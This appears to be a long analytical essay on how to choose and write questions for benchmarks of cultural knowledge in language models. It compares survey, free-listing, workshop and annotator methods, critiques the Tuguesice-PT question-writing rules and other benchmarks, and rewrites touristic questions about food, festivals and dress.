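That later question was whether any part of the respondent's culture should never appear in generative AI tools. The share who said yes ranged from 23% in Mexico to 43% in Cameroon, and their examples included prayers, ancestral libations and historical traumas. One Brazilian objected to samba and Carnival "in a commercial and decontextualized manner". A test question about a ritual differs from an AI-generated picture of it, but a builder who plans to ask about sacred matters would do well to check first whether members of the culture object.

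### Sorting the answers

For nine of the countries, MacMurray van Liemt and colleagues used a language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, to sort the written answers about important artifacts and practices into 11 subject categories, plus "other". The categories came from an existing academic scheme, so the people who answered in their own words had no say in how their answers were grouped.

The researchers call the shares for a country its Cultural Importance Vector, a list of numbers that add up to 1. They use it to assess what language models write about the country.

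| Subject | Average of nine countries | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buildings and places | 45.2% | Brazil, 31.7% | Japan, 55.6% |
| Social practices and customs | 14.2% | Italy, 6.6% | Indonesia, 21.3% |
| Cuisine | 7.2% | India, 1.4% | France, 14.3% |
| Values, norms, beliefs and morality | 6.7% | Mexico, 2.0% | Brazil, 11.6% |
| Communication | 6.2% | India, 0.6% | South Korea, 13.7% |
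| Performance and art | 5.9% | Japan, 2.2% | Italy, 12.1% |
| Important figures | 3.4% | India, 1.2% | South Korea, 6.7% |
| Religious rituals | 3.4% | South Korea, 0.8% | India, 9.9% |
| Events | 2.9% | South Korea, 0.2% | Brazil, 7.5% |
| Fashion and style | 1.5% | Brazil, 0% | Indonesia, 6.2% |
| Sports | 0.5% | Four countries, 0% | Brazil, 2.4% |

The table assigns each respondent one label, so it does not show how often people mention each subject. The paper is unclear on this point, because its instruction to Gemini says to choose the one category that fits the answer best, while the printed examples carry up to four labels each. But the French percentages confirm that each person got one label, since they correspond to whole numbers of people (182 for buildings and places, 73 for cuisine, 7 for fashion and so on) that add up to exactly 510, the number of respondents in France.

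The French respondent who answered "the baguette, the beret and snails" counts once, presumably under cuisine, so the beret is not recorded. If everyone in a country named a monument and then a dish, cuisine might get nothing. The researchers checked 258 of the labelled answers and found 97% of the labels accurate, but they checked only whether a label matched something in the answer, not whether it left something out.

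The 1.5% for fashion therefore means very few people wrote mainly about clothes. Counting every mention would give higher figures for clothes and food, perhaps much higher.

### What the answers do to the complaint about clichés

Even with that caution, the answers partly support critics of touristic benchmarks. Cuisine and events were the main subject of about 10% of replies, whereas food and holidays make up 62% of BLEnD's multiple-choice items. The comparison is rough, since BLEnD's builders wanted to cover everyday life and had no reason to ask about monuments. But nothing in the survey suggests that members would want a test of their culture to be mostly about food and festivals.

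Asking members what matters does not by itself get rid of clichés. A builder who followed the importance vectors would devote nearly half the questions to buildings and places, which are what visitors go to a country to see. These questions would be important to members by this measure but would have hardly any discriminative power, since a model could answer most of them from a single guidebook.

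The smaller categories look more promising. Communication was the main subject for 14% of South Koreans, 11% of Germans and 10% of the French. One Brazilian answered only "accents", and an Italian listed "our body language" between cooking and schooling. A German wrote about Christmas lights at home, painting Easter eggs, and a funfair that comes to Hamburg three times a year. That answer includes festivals, but as something a family does, and test writers could use it to write questions that a visitor could not answer.

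### Why members name monuments

The wording probably explains part of this, because the word "artifact" tends to make people think of objects. When the same survey asked what culture was, without mentioning artifacts, the answers were much more about beliefs and customs. The respondents also knew from the start that the survey was about culture and generative AI, which many of them probably thought of as a way to make pictures. And if they answered the questions in the order van Liemt and colleagues describe, they had just ticked religion and family on a list and may have thought they should name something else next.

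The category labels exaggerate the effect. An Indian respondent who named the Ram temple in Ayodhya and the birthplace of Krishna in Mathura was counted under "buildings and places", as was a Japanese respondent who wrote only "shrines and temples". A worshipper would hardly think of these as architecture. Some unknown part of the 45% is about religion, which would help to reconcile the written answers with the ticked boxes.

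None of this explains the baguette, the beret and the snails. Another French respondent listed bread, wine and cheese, a beret, a sailor's top and a moustache for the men, and a language with a lot of gestures and a grumbling tone. That respondent may well have been joking. Respondents may also have been presenting a front stage to a foreign company, or they may have picked up the image of the Frenchman in a beret from the same films and advertisements as everyone else. In these cases members are describing themselves as outsiders see them.

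But people who give such answers may also mean them. Most French homes have bread on the table every day, and someone can care about it without thinking of tourists. The German who wrote "Berlin wall" may have been thinking of a souvenir shop or of a family that the wall divided, and the answer is too short to show which.

A benchmark builder could find out fairly cheaply whether people are naming what matters to them or repeating what outsiders expect. The builder could ask people why they chose what they chose, or ask half the sample what matters to them and the other half what foreigners think of first. If the two lists were much the same, the builder would have reason to suspect that people were reciting the outsiders' list. None of the survey questions that van Liemt and colleagues report does either. Until somebody has asked, guesses about the answer, including mine, would be out of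 place in a benchmark's documentation.

### Free listing

Anthropologists have used another method, free listing, since the early 1980s. An interviewer asks a person to name everything that comes to mind under some heading and writes down the answers in order. *Practical Guidance for Studies Using Freelisting Interviews* (Keddem, Barg and Frasso, 2021) recommends about 20 interviews for a fairly uniform group, because further interviews seldom add anything new. An interview can take as little as five minutes. The paper also suggests a practice round, such as naming animals, because people are not used to answering in lists.

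Twenty interviews of five minutes each take less than two hours of talk, so a benchmark builder can collect separate lists from the young and the old, or from a city and a village, and see whether they differ.

The usual way to combine the lists is a score called Smith's salience index, or Smith's S. It assumes that people name the things that are most prominent in their minds early, and that many people name them. If a person lists L things, the one in place R scores (L − R + 1) / L. In a list of three, the scores are 1, 0.67 and 0.33. Anything the person did not name scores 0. Smith's S for a thing is its average score over everybody interviewed, so it runs from 0 to 1. (Keddem and colleagues print the formula without the "+ 1", which would give the last thing on every list a score of 0.)

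Suppose four people in an imaginary town list what they would miss if they moved away. All the figures in this table are invented.

| | Person A | Person B | Person C | Person D | Smith's S |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sunday lunch with the family | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.80 | 0.74 |
| The cathedral | 0 | 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| The dialect | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0 | 0.40 | 0.48 |
| The town festival | 0.75 | 0 | 0.33 | 0.20 | 0.32 |
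| Football | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.60 | 0.21 |

Sunday lunch scores well above the other items because all four people named it, although only one put it first. If a researcher had kept only the first thing each person said, the cathedral would have ranked first, with two of the four answers. The cathedral, which two people named and both put first, scores almost the same as the dialect, which three people named.

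With real data the list is much longer, and most of its items have only one or two mentions each. Researchers plot the scores from highest to lowest and look for the point where the curve flattens. *Food Salience and the Nutrition Transition in Kiribati* used this point as the cut-off for lists of foods from 399 people. It also rescaled each person's scores to add up to 1, so that people with long lists did not count for more than people with short ones.

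Someone still has to decide which answers belong together. "Sunday lunch with the family" could go under food or family, and in the example that choice would determine which of the two looked important. Keddem and colleagues advise researchers to build the groups from the respondents' own words, have more than one person do it, and involve members of the community. In *Parental perspectives on children's social learning in four cultures*, a second researcher re-sorted a tenth of the answers and agreed with the first on 85% of them.

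A more serious difficulty is that culture is a very broad topic. *Considerations for Collecting Freelists in the Field* (2005) warns that free listing works badly for broad topics, because people work through one mental subcategory at a time and leave things out. *The Freelisting Method* (2017) adds that they may forget common things. The solution is to collect lists in stages. An interviewer might first ask which parts of life matter most to people in the town, then ask for a separate list for each, such as what people do when somebody dies. Brewer (2002), in *Supplementary Interviewing Techniques to Maximize Output in Free Listing Tasks*, also recommends using simple prompts and reading the list back to the person.

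A high Smith's S score also doesn't prove that something matters. *Transformation of traditional knowledge of medicinal plants*, a study of Tyrolean emigrants, cautions that its lists show which plants people know, not how important the plants are in practice. Monuments, too, are easy to remember because they are famous. The score therefore measures something between how widely shared an item is and how important it is, and a French person asked to list French things may begin with the baguette. "What would you miss if you moved away?" seems less likely to produce that answer than "What is French culture?", but a benchmark builder should try both wordings before relying on either.

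Averages can also hide disagreement within a group. Keddem and colleagues describe a check called consensus analysis, which looks for a single pattern of agreement behind people's answers. If the strongest pattern is less than three times as strong as the next, the researcher assumes that the group holds more than one view. A benchmark builder who got that result for a whole country would have good reason to make separate lists for groups within it.

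### Games and workshops

A list records what comes to mind quickly. To get further, researchers usually have to let people talk to each other, as Seth, Ahuja and colleagues (2024) did in India for *DOSA*. With 260 participants, they collected 615 "social artifacts", meaning things that most members of a culture know and identify with. They planned to cover 19 states but got no data from Madhya Pradesh.

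The researchers began with an online survey that asked people to name five artifacts that were important to the culture of their state and widely known there, which produced 267 artifacts. The survey gave examples to guide people's thinking, including a sweet from Rajasthan, silk saris from Karnataka, and parks, monuments and beaches. The researchers threw out replies that repeated the examples, but respondents had already learned from them what sort of thing to name.

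Six new people from each state then played a guessing game in pairs. One player described an artifact from the survey in up to five clues, and the other had two guesses. The clues had to be things that most people in the state would know and that distinguished the artifact from others. A session lasted 60 to 90 minutes, and each player received a 500-rupee voucher. At the end, the researchers asked what was missing from the list, and the players named another 348 artifacts.

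The players agreed that the artifacts from the survey were important and well known, but said that many were popular all over India. Playing the game had reminded them of other things, which one player described as "very implicit to us". This is the best evidence so far that an hour of conversation can produce better answers for a benchmark than the ones people give first.

Tests on language models support this. Seth and colleagues asked four models to guess the artifacts from the clues. GPT-4, the best of the four, got about 57% of the survey's artifacts and about 28% of those that came up after the game, across all the states combined. Its score fell from 45% to 9% in Assam but hardly changed in Kerala. The comparison is not quite fair, because three players had described each of the survey's artifacts under the rules of the game, while the later ones came with whatever description the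 players offered in conversation. Poorer clues may therefore explain some of the drop.

The clues may be more useful to a question writer than the artifacts. The *jaapi*, for example, is a bamboo hat from Assam that a book on Indian costume would probably include. The players said that farmers, fishermen and tea garden workers wear it, that people now also give it as a present, and that the souvenir version sometimes has velvet designs. A question about how to tell a working hat from a souvenir would involve costume and tourism, but it would hardly be a touristic cliché.

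Both stages of the method were in English, and the survey was open only to people with at least 12 years of schooling. Only six players represented Uttar Pradesh, which has more than 200 million inhabitants. The researchers treat the second player as a check on the first, but people often go along with a partner, and in a larger workshop one confident speaker can determine how the whole group describes its culture. Workshops are therefore useful for extending and explaining a list, but they do not reliably show how many people agree with it.

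### Watching instead of asking

Members will not mention some customs in interviews because they do not notice them. An observer in a kitchen or a waiting room can record who serves whom, who speaks first and how long a visitor must refuse before accepting a second helping. Anthropologists often spend a year or more on such work, which is too long for most benchmark projects. A faster substitute is to have a few members describe the previous day hour by hour, then ask them about whatever they mention only briefly.

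Observation cannot show that members regard something as their own. Anyone who walks down a Portuguese street can see how tall the apartment buildings usually are, but an observer would have to ask somebody whether that height counts as culture. The results of observation are best used as material for interviews.

### Leaving it to the annotators

The easiest procedure is to let the annotators decide what matters. In most benchmarks they do so by default, because they write about whatever occurs to them. In *CAReDiO*, Yao, Yi and colleagues (2026) at least had annotators rate importance explicitly. CAReDiO is a method for producing material to train models on particular cultures, 15 so far. It aims for material that is both central to a culture and different from what people in other cultures would say, or roughly, material that is important and distinctive.

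A language model writes the questions and answers. It also plays the members of the culture, 15 ordinary people and several experts, and scores how typical of the culture each point is. This costs very little, but the scores reflect how the model already represents the culture. That may be acceptable in training material, but it would be circular in a benchmark, which is meant to test whether that representation is accurate.

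Yao and colleagues then hired three native annotators per country to compare CAReDiO's material with earlier datasets. The annotators rated accuracy from 1 to 5 and salience, meaning how representative and important the content was, from 1 to 3. CAReDiO's material scored higher on both. It deals largely with values, such as respect for one's parents in China. Yao and colleagues describe elements like tea culture in an earlier dataset as often superficial.

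The ratings are not useful evidence that members care more about values than about food, because the instructions already ranked values higher. Annotators were to give a 2 to content about "secondary or surface-level aspects", such as food and clothing, and a 3 only to central values, core beliefs and highly representative features. They also had to attend a training session on the scale. An annotator who thought Sunday lunch was central to family life would have had to mark it down or ignore the guidance. Good agreement between annotators does not make the ratings better evidence, because they all learned the same rule.

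The Google survey does not support the rule either. Across the nine countries, slightly fewer people wrote mainly about values, norms, beliefs and morality than about cuisine. The ranking therefore came from the researchers, not from members. The result does not show that food matters more, because people may live by values they never think to mention.

The builder could get fairer ratings by dropping the examples and asking something like "How much would it bother you if a test of our culture left this out?" The builder could also mix in a few subjects that fairly clearly matter little to the culture, such as the height of apartment buildings. If annotators rated those as highly as everything else, their other ratings would not be very useful.

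## Writing the questions

After listing the subjects that members of a culture care about, a question writer still has to turn each one into a question with an answer that a program can check. If Sunday lunch matters in a town, the easiest such question to write is what people eat.

Branco and colleagues give the most detailed instructions for this step, in fifteen rules for the people writing Tuguesice-PT, their benchmark of Portuguese culture. The rules deliberately leave "culture" undefined. The researchers wanted writers who had grown up in Portugal and still lived there, and let them show through their questions what the culture consists of. Nine undergraduates aged 19 to 25 wrote the questions. After a trial round they discussed their questions with the researchers, who reworded a few of the rules as a result. A separate team removed duplicates and checked questions against the rules.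 A poster on the project by Branco, Silva and colleagues, *Beyond Art Masterpieces or Touristic Clichés*, lists 1,054 proposed questions and 500 adjudicated ones. The researchers tested models on a version with 327 questions.

Branco and colleagues write that all but one of the earlier benchmarks they reviewed lacked guidelines for annotators. This is wrong about BLEnD, whose guidelines Myung and colleagues print in an appendix. BLEnD's writers had to avoid factual questions as far as possible, while the Portuguese students writing for Branco and colleagues could ask only factual ones.

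### Seven rules about form

Each rule comes with examples. Many of the rejected examples come from questions the students proposed. The tables shorten some of the wording.

| Rule | Accepted | Rejected |
|---|---|---|
| L1. Keep the question simple | Who was the finance minister during the COVID pandemic? | Who was the most successful finance minister, given the course of debt and inflation? |
| L2. Ask for one thing, not a list | What is the capital of stone soup? | What are the main tourist attractions in our country? |
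| L3. Ask about a fact | When did the newest bridge in the capital open? | Who is right about legalising abortion? |
| L4. Allow only one answer | In what year did the republican revolution take place? | What is the main form of public transport in large cities? |
| L5. Get the answer right | Slavery ended in 1869 | Slavery ended in 1761 (only the trade did) |
| L6. Do not rely on missing context | Who has scored the most goals for the national team? | What is the trend in the interior of the country? |
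| L7. No yes-or-no questions | None given | Is the sardine a fish caught off our coast? |

Most of these rules exist because the scoring program can only look for a short string of text in the model's reply. Yes-or-no questions would also let a model earn half the points by guessing.

The rules on facts and single answers also keep out generic statements. "What do young people usually drink at a night club?" breaks both rules. If a question is factual, two checkers who disagree about the answer can look it up.

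But rules about form cannot exclude a question whose subject is touristic. The question about tourist attractions failed because its answer is a list. "What is the most visited monument in the country?" has a single factual answer and would pass all seven rules.

The single-answer rule is also harder to follow than it looks. Portugal had three finance ministers between its first COVID lockdown and May 2023, when the World Health Organization declared the emergency over, so the accepted example for L1 breaks L4. Another accepted question asks when the present democratic regime began, and a Portuguese person could reasonably say 1974, the year of the revolution, or 1976, the year of the constitution. If the people who wrote the rules can miss this, other question writers will too. It is probably worth having a second reader look for a rival answer to each question.

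### Five rules about the insider's point of view

| Rule | Accepted | Rejected |
|---|---|---|
| E1. Write in the Portuguese of Portugal | A question about travel by *autocarro* (bus) | The same question with the Brazilian word, *ônibus* |
| E2. Ask about something specific to Portuguese culture | How many World Cups has the national soccer team won? | How many electrons does nitrogen have? Where do surfers ride the world's biggest waves? |
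| E3. Ask what anyone who grew up and went to school in Portugal knows | Who was the first king? | Who founded *Diário de Notícias*? |
| E4. Avoid stereotypes, slang and so on | None given | What do people usually say about politics? |
| E5. Rely on information at least three years old | Who was prime minister during the pandemic? | Who is prime minister now? |

The wave question best shows the purpose of the scope rule (E2). The answer is Nazaré, a Portuguese fishing town, and plenty of Portuguese people must be proud of it. Branco and colleagues do not explain why they reject the question, but the likely reason is that the answer is the same everywhere. A surfer in Hawaii would also say Nazaré. The rule rightly requires the answer itself to be distinctive, and here it also happens to exclude a fact that the tourist trade has promoted heavily.

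The accepted question meets this standard less well. Portugal's men have never won the World Cup, but neither have Angola's, Mozambique's or those of most other countries. The answer could also have changed in July 2026 if Portugal had won the tournament instead of Spain (DW, *Spain wins second World Cup after beating Argentina in final*, 2026). The three-year rule does not prevent this, because "none" is based on old information until a team wins.

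The rule on knowledge (E3) is the most valuable of the fifteen. It directly requires questions to test knowledge that people in the culture share, which allows a question about the first king but excludes one about a minor novelist. Without it, writers who want hard questions tend to ask about facts that only specialists know.

Its weakness is that the writer has to guess what everybody knows. Students of 20 have just left school and may overestimate how much of it others remember. A Portuguese person of 70 went to school under the dictatorship, which taught its own version of the country's history. The mention of school also matters. Schools, unlike families, are meant to teach everyone the same things, so a writer looking for something every Portuguese person knows will think of a history lesson sooner than of what people do at a funeral.

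"Avoid stereotypes" (E4) is the only rule that explicitly addresses clichés, and it gives no way to identify one. Its rejected example, "What do people usually say about politics?", does not help much. The question is vague, so it would fail the rules on facts and single answers anyway, and it is hard to say which stereotype it contains. A student who had written a question about sardines or the Belém pastry could not tell from this rule whether to delete it.

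Leaving the rule open has some merit. An example can narrow a rule too much, as the one about childcare did in BLEnD's guidelines. The students could also bring doubtful cases to their meetings with the researchers, which may have taught them more than a definition would. But a builder who has only the printed rules needs something firmer. One simple test is to have the writer put down, next to the right answer, what a foreign visitor would probably guess. If the two match, a second person reviews the question. Members of a culture are not reliable judges of what foreigners know, so this catches only the obvious cases, but that is still better than leaving everything to taste.

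The ban on slang is more doubtful, because slang is good evidence that somebody belongs to a group and few guidebooks cover it well. The case for the ban is that slang changes quickly and differs by age, so a question about it would often fail the rule on knowledge.

### Three rules about discriminative power

| Rule | Accepted | Rejected |
|---|---|---|
| D1. Ask as in casual conversation, without naming the country and avoiding proper names | In what year did the republican revolution take place? | Which Portuguese city do people call the "Venice of Portugal"? |
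| D2. Ideally, ChatGPT and similar models should get it wrong | When were the first legislative elections after the dictatorship? | Which athlete do people call the "black panther"? |
| D3. The answer should differ in other Portuguese-speaking countries | When did the most recent democratic regime begin? | What was the dictatorship that ruled for most of the 20th century called? |

The questions leave out the country because people do not mention it when they talk to a chatbot. Someone in Lisbon who asks about school holidays or tax returns expects an answer that applies in Lisbon. A benchmark that puts "in Portugal" into every question cannot show whether a model would give such an answer without being told the country.

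Names of people and places can also give the answer away. Branco and colleagues make this criticism of BertaQA, a benchmark of Basque culture whose questions often name Basque people and places. A model can infer from such a name which culture the question is about, and so narrow down the possible answers.

However, the rule conflicts with two of the rules about form. The answer to "Who was the first king?" depends on the country, so the question has a single answer only if the reader knows which country is meant. The language gives a clue, but *Quem foi o primeiro rei?* is written the same way in Portugal and Brazil, and Brazil has about twenty times as many people. A model that replies "Of which country?" gets no point, even though its reply is not a mistake.

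A question that doesn't name a country therefore tests both whether the model knows the answer and whether it assumes the question is about Portugal. Both are worth knowing, and Branco and colleagues separate them by asking every question again after telling the model to assume Portuguese culture. Without the second run, a builder cannot tell which one caused a low score.

Leaving out the country can also make an easy question look hard. If a question asks for the top scorer without naming Portugal, a model that answers for Brazil will get it wrong. But the answer is Cristiano Ronaldo, possibly the best-known Portuguese person alive, and nearly any football fan in the world could give it if the question named the country. The omission is the only source of difficulty, so the question tests almost no insider knowledge.

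The ban on proper names also excludes many of the things members of a culture would actually talk about. Portuguese people in casual conversation talk about São João, the midsummer feast in Porto, and about particular shops, singers and television programmes. A better rule would ban only names that give away the answer.

The second rule (D2) keeps the benchmark from being too easy at release. But models also fail questions that are ambiguous or have a wrong answer in the key, so selecting questions that models fail also selects bad ones. D2 can also conflict with the rule on knowledge. The Portuguese elected an assembly to write the constitution in 1975 and the first parliament under it in 1976. Asked when that first parliament was elected, many Portuguese people would probably say 1975, as a chatbot might. A question that neither members of the culture nor models can answer has no discriminative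 power.

The third rule (D3) follows from the first. If a question does not name the country and has the same answer in Portugal and Brazil, a correct reply does not show which country the model was describing. The rejected question about the dictatorship has this problem. The regime called itself the Estado Novo and also ruled Angola and Mozambique, so people there would give the same answer. Brazil also had its own Estado Novo, from 1937 to 1945.

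### Kings, dates and football

The 15 rules come with 12 different accepted questions. Five ask for a year, three ask for the name of a king or a minister, and two are about football. Of the other two, one is about the length of a bus journey and one is about the capital of stone soup. None is about family, manners, religion or a festival.

These are close to the encyclopedic questions that Branco and colleagues criticise in other benchmarks. Wikipedia has an article on every king of Portugal, so information about the first king is available on the web even if, as they might reply, everyone in Portugal has heard of him.

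The examples may not be typical of the benchmark, because each one only has to illustrate its own rule and the poster mentions 21 domains. The researchers sensibly keep the questions offline so that nobody trains a model on them, but this makes it hard for outsiders to check how typical the examples are.

Even so, the rules together push writers in this direction. Requiring facts discourages questions about customs that nobody has written down. Requiring a single answer excludes anything that families do differently, and requiring a short answer excludes reasons. The question must also be about something everybody in the country knows, and much of what meets all four requirements is what children learn at school. Each rule is reasonable by itself, but a benchmark builder who wants questions about everyday life will have to relax at least one, most easily the requirement for a single answer.

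The stone soup question shows that the rules do not keep out tourist material either. *Estremadura and the Ribatejo*, a travel guide from Fodor's, introduces the town of Almeirim with the same phrase, "capital of stone soup". Like the rejected question about the Venice of Portugal, the stone soup question gives a nickname and asks for the town. But the guide also says that people come to Almeirim from all over Portugal, and few foreigners have heard of it. The phrase may therefore be a cliché to Portuguese day trippers but insider knowledge to everyone else.

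### Dress as a signal

Requiring an answer that differs from those of other countries (D3) may produce questions about differences that matter little to the people themselves. Barth (1969), in *Ethnic Groups and Boundaries*, argued against defining an ethnic group by a list of its members' customs. In his view, people are a group because they and others treat them as one. They use some features as "signals and emblems of differences", ignore others, and sometimes play down large differences. Nobody can predict which features a group will choose.

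Dress, language, the shape of houses and general style of life often serve as signals of group identity. Barth distinguished these signals from a group's basic values, the standards by which its members judge how well somebody behaves. He directed attention to the boundary between groups rather than the "cultural stuff" inside it.

This gives some support to questions about dress. If members use a garment to recognise each other, it is part of how the group works and not just a show for visitors. A good question would be about a detail of the garment that members notice and outsiders overlook, as with the two kinds of *jaapi* in Assam.

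It also shows that a benchmark can miss important parts of a culture if every answer has to differ from the neighbours'. Differences mark the boundary between two cultures, but most of what lies within that boundary may be shared with the neighbours. For example, Portuguese and Brazilian families both choose godparents for their children. If people in both countries expect the same things of a godparent, D3 rules out a question about those expectations, although godparents may matter more to a Portuguese family than any king does.

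Barth's example of the Pathans, a people of Pakistan and Afghanistan, illustrates the same point. Southern Pathans disapproved so strongly of how Pathans in the Swat valley behaved that they called them "no longer Pathan". By outward criteria, the people of Swat did resemble the neighbouring Panjabis more closely. But when Barth explained the circumstances in Swat, the southerners agreed that these people were Pathans and grudgingly admitted that they might act the same way there. A question writer who relied on visible customs would have wrongly excluded the people of Swat from the Pathans, so the standards by which the southerners judged behaviour were a better guide.

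The choice of comparison countries also affects which customs qualify. Branco and colleagues compare Portugal with other Portuguese-speaking countries, because a model is likely to confuse these with Portugal when someone writes in Portuguese. They do not include Spain, so a custom that the Portuguese share with the Spanish can pass. A benchmark in English or Arabic would need comparisons with many countries, and a strict version of D3 would leave very little to ask about.

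A builder can test what distinguishes a culture without excluding what it shares with its neighbours by dividing the benchmark in two. One part would contain questions whose answers differ from those in neighbouring cultures, and would not name the country. The other would cover subjects that members of the culture consider important, whether or not other cultures share them, and would name the country. The two parts need separate scores because the first shows whether a model can tell the culture from its neighbours and the second shows whether it knows the culture.

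### What other benchmarks tell their writers

Recent benchmarks give their writers quite different instructions, and none has a test for clichés.

| Benchmark | Writers | Who should know the answer | Attitude to facts | Attitude to markers and stereotypes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tuguesice-PT | Nine students | Anyone who grew up and went to school in Portugal | Required | Avoid stereotypes |
| SemEval-2026 Task 7 | Native speakers, then translators | People from that background | Avoid purely factual questions | Avoid stereotypes |
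| Global PIQA | Mostly researchers who speak the language | An average native speaker | One solution must be clearly right | Local foods and customs encouraged |
| IndQA | 261 experts | Experts set the standard | Reasoning preferred | No rule described |

In *SemEval-2026 Task 7*, Ousidhoum, Myung and colleagues (2026) extend BLEnD to 33 combinations of language and culture and largely keep BLEnD's rules. They ask writers to avoid stereotypical questions, such as who does the house chores. Their example of a good question is when people in a region typically have dinner, answered with a clock time. A clock time is easier to score than "late", but the question is still generic.

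For most of the new places, the team translated the existing English questions. For some places it only changed the country, so a question about the most common snack for American schoolchildren became one about Australian schoolchildren. As in BLEnD, annotators could mark a question as not applying to their culture. Ousidhoum and colleagues give the example of a Bulgarian asked about the Mid-Autumn Festival, which is celebrated in East Asia. This option prevents a false answer, but it doesn't add the question a Bulgarian would have asked instead.

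*Global PIQA* (2025) goes furthest in letting members of a culture choose what to ask about. More than 350 contributors in over 65 countries wrote questions in their own languages, without a fixed list of topics. Each question gives one right and one wrong solution to an everyday problem. One group spent a month adapting sentences it had heard from family and friends, and another read its questions aloud to parents and grandparents. Others took ideas from recipe blogs and how-to books.

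The guidelines asked for things that an average native speaker would know, and encouraged "local foods, places, everyday objects, customs, traditions" and so on. The question format makes clichés less likely, even though these topics seem to invite them. A question about how to do something with a dish is less likely to be a touristic cliché than a question about which dish the country is famous for.

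The organisers then marked a question as culturally specific if it met at least one of three criteria: it contained words that do not translate well into English, such as the names of dishes or local brands; it described a particular holiday, tradition or saying; or its right solution varied by region. Only the last criterion concerns the answer. Any question that mentions a local dish or holiday can meet one of the other two, and the organisers preferred culturally specific questions when they chose the final 100 for each language.

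As an invented example, suppose a question asks whether to soak *bacalhau*, Portuguese salted cod, in water or oil before cooking it. The Portuguese word makes the question culturally specific by the first criterion. But if the writer replaces *bacalhau* with "heavily salted fish", the answer stays the same, and anyone who has cooked can work it out. This substitution is a useful check for any question about a marker, because if a plain description works just as well, the marker adds nothing to the question.

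The first criterion is also defined from an English speaker's point of view. Questions written in English can hardly contain words that do not translate into English, and only 13% of them count as culturally specific, compared with all of the questions from Spain, Italy and Turkey. Part of the difference must come from what the contributors chose to write. Still, the definition makes English speakers seem to have little culture of their own, much as tourists notice customs only abroad. *Global PIQA* concedes that stereotypes may remain even though native speakers wrote the questions.

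OpenAI's *Introducing IndQA* (2025) describes a benchmark of 2,278 difficult questions in 12 languages, written by 261 experts. The experts include a Telugu actor and screenwriter, a chess grandmaster who coaches top players, and a professor of architecture who works on the temples of Odisha. Their questions cover ten domains, ranging from law and ethics to food and everyday life. For each question, they also listed what a good answer should include or avoid, with points for each item, and a model marks answers against this list.

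With a list of criteria, a question no longer needs a single short answer. An expert can ask why people do something, or when they don't, and can make avoiding a cliché one of the criteria. A program that searches for a string of text cannot grade answers this way. However, the score now depends on the judgement of another model, which may have learned the same clichés.

Specialists also bring back the problem that the rule on knowledge (E3) was meant to solve. A professor who studies temples knows things that most people in Odisha do not, and a hard question about a temple may test architectural history. OpenAI says it wanted to capture "the things that matter to people where they live", but it does not mention asking those people in its announcement.

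IndQA's builders kept only questions that most of OpenAI's strongest models at the time could not answer acceptably. OpenAI acknowledges that this may put its own models at a disadvantage against those of other companies. Any benchmark whose writers test their draft questions on ChatGPT may disadvantage OpenAI's models in the same way.

### Keeping food, festivals and dress

None of this requires a builder to give up food, festivals or dress. The simplest way to keep them is to stop asking for the name of the marker and ask about what people do with it. Four kinds of question are useful:

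- **Practice:** how do you do it properly?
- **Occasion:** when do people do it, and when would it be out of place?
- **Obligation:** who has to do it, and for whom?
- **Exception:** who need not do it, or what happens when it goes wrong?

Such questions can still make the mistake of asking what people usually do. It helps to ask about the rule instead of the habit. Anyone who grew up with the custom can say what a guest should bring to a dinner, but somebody has to count to find out what most guests bring. People who break a rule also generally know that they are breaking it. Barth's standards of behaviour are rules of this kind. Members can disagree about rules too, but they know the subject at first hand.

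A question about a cultural marker, such as a dish or a festival, is legitimate if members of the culture named the subject as important when asked, and if most outsiders would not guess the answer. It is also legitimate if the benchmark's builder reports the result specifically as knowledge of food or festivals.

A benchmark can even include a few openly clichéd questions, such as which country fado comes from. A model that answers these incorrectly lacks guidebook-level knowledge, which a builder may want to find out. Ten such questions do no harm if they are scored separately.

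### Five questions rewritten

The table lists two or three questions about each of five touristic subjects. The first question about stone soup comes from Branco and colleagues, and the first about New Year from BLEnD. The others are invented. Their answers follow well-known customs, but a benchmark builder would have to confirm each one with members of the culture. The ratings are guesses.

| Question | Answer | Sharedness | Distinctiveness | Importance | Outsider familiarity |
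|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| What is the capital of stone soup? (Portugal) | Almeirim | High | High | Low | Medium |
| Who made soup out of a stone? | A friar | High | High | Low | Low |
| What is the traditional British takeaway? | Fish and chips | High | High | Medium | High |
| What do you put on chips besides salt? | Vinegar | High | Medium | Medium | Medium |
| What does an Edinburgh chip shop offer you with the salt? | Sauce | High in Edinburgh | High | Medium | Low |
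| What do people in Lisbon eat on the feast of Saint Anthony? | Grilled sardines | High | Medium | High | High |
| Which plant do people give each other in June? | *Manjerico* | High | High | Medium | Medium |
| How should you smell a *manjerico*? | With your hand | Medium | High | Medium | Low |
| What do students in Coimbra traditionally wear? | A black suit and cape | High | High | Medium | Medium |
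| What should a student never do to the cape? | Wash it | Medium | High | Medium | Low |
| What do people do to celebrate New Year's Day in Greece? | Many things | High | Medium | High | High |
| What do people hide in the New Year's cake? | A coin | High | Medium | High | Medium |
| Who gets the first slice? | Christ | Medium | High | High | Low |

Rewriting a question makes it less familiar to outsiders in every case, but it does not make the subject more important to the culture. If the Portuguese do not care about stone soup, a clever question about it will not make the benchmark represent them better, because that depends on which subjects the builder chose.

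**Stone soup.** The original question asks for a nickname. The story behind the name is more useful than the soup's ingredients, because recipes vary. In the version in Fodor's *Local Legends*, a friar too proud to beg asks only for a pot, drops a stone into the boiling water, and then talks a housewife into adding salt, sausage and potatoes. Many countries have this story with a different hero, often a soldier or a tramp. In Brazil it is usually the trickster Pedro Malasartes. "Who made soup out of a stone?" therefore names no country, has a short answer, and gets a different reply in Brazil, so it satisfies all three rules on discriminative power if chatbots get it wrong. The story still comes from a travel guide, which shows that guidebook material can be useful.

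Asking what people put on chips tests a practice rather than the name of a dish. The usual answer in Britain is vinegar, but this is not very distinctive, since many Canadians use it too. The next step is to ask about a difference that members of the culture notice themselves. Chip shops in Edinburgh offer "salt and sauce", with a thin brown sauce, while those in Glasgow offer salt and vinegar, and people from the two cities argue about it. This difference is a boundary signal in Barth's sense, between neighbours whom a foreigner would hardly tell apart. The question has to name Edinburgh, which breaks the rule against proper names, and it belongs in a test of Edinburgh or Scotland because many people in the south of England would not know the answer.

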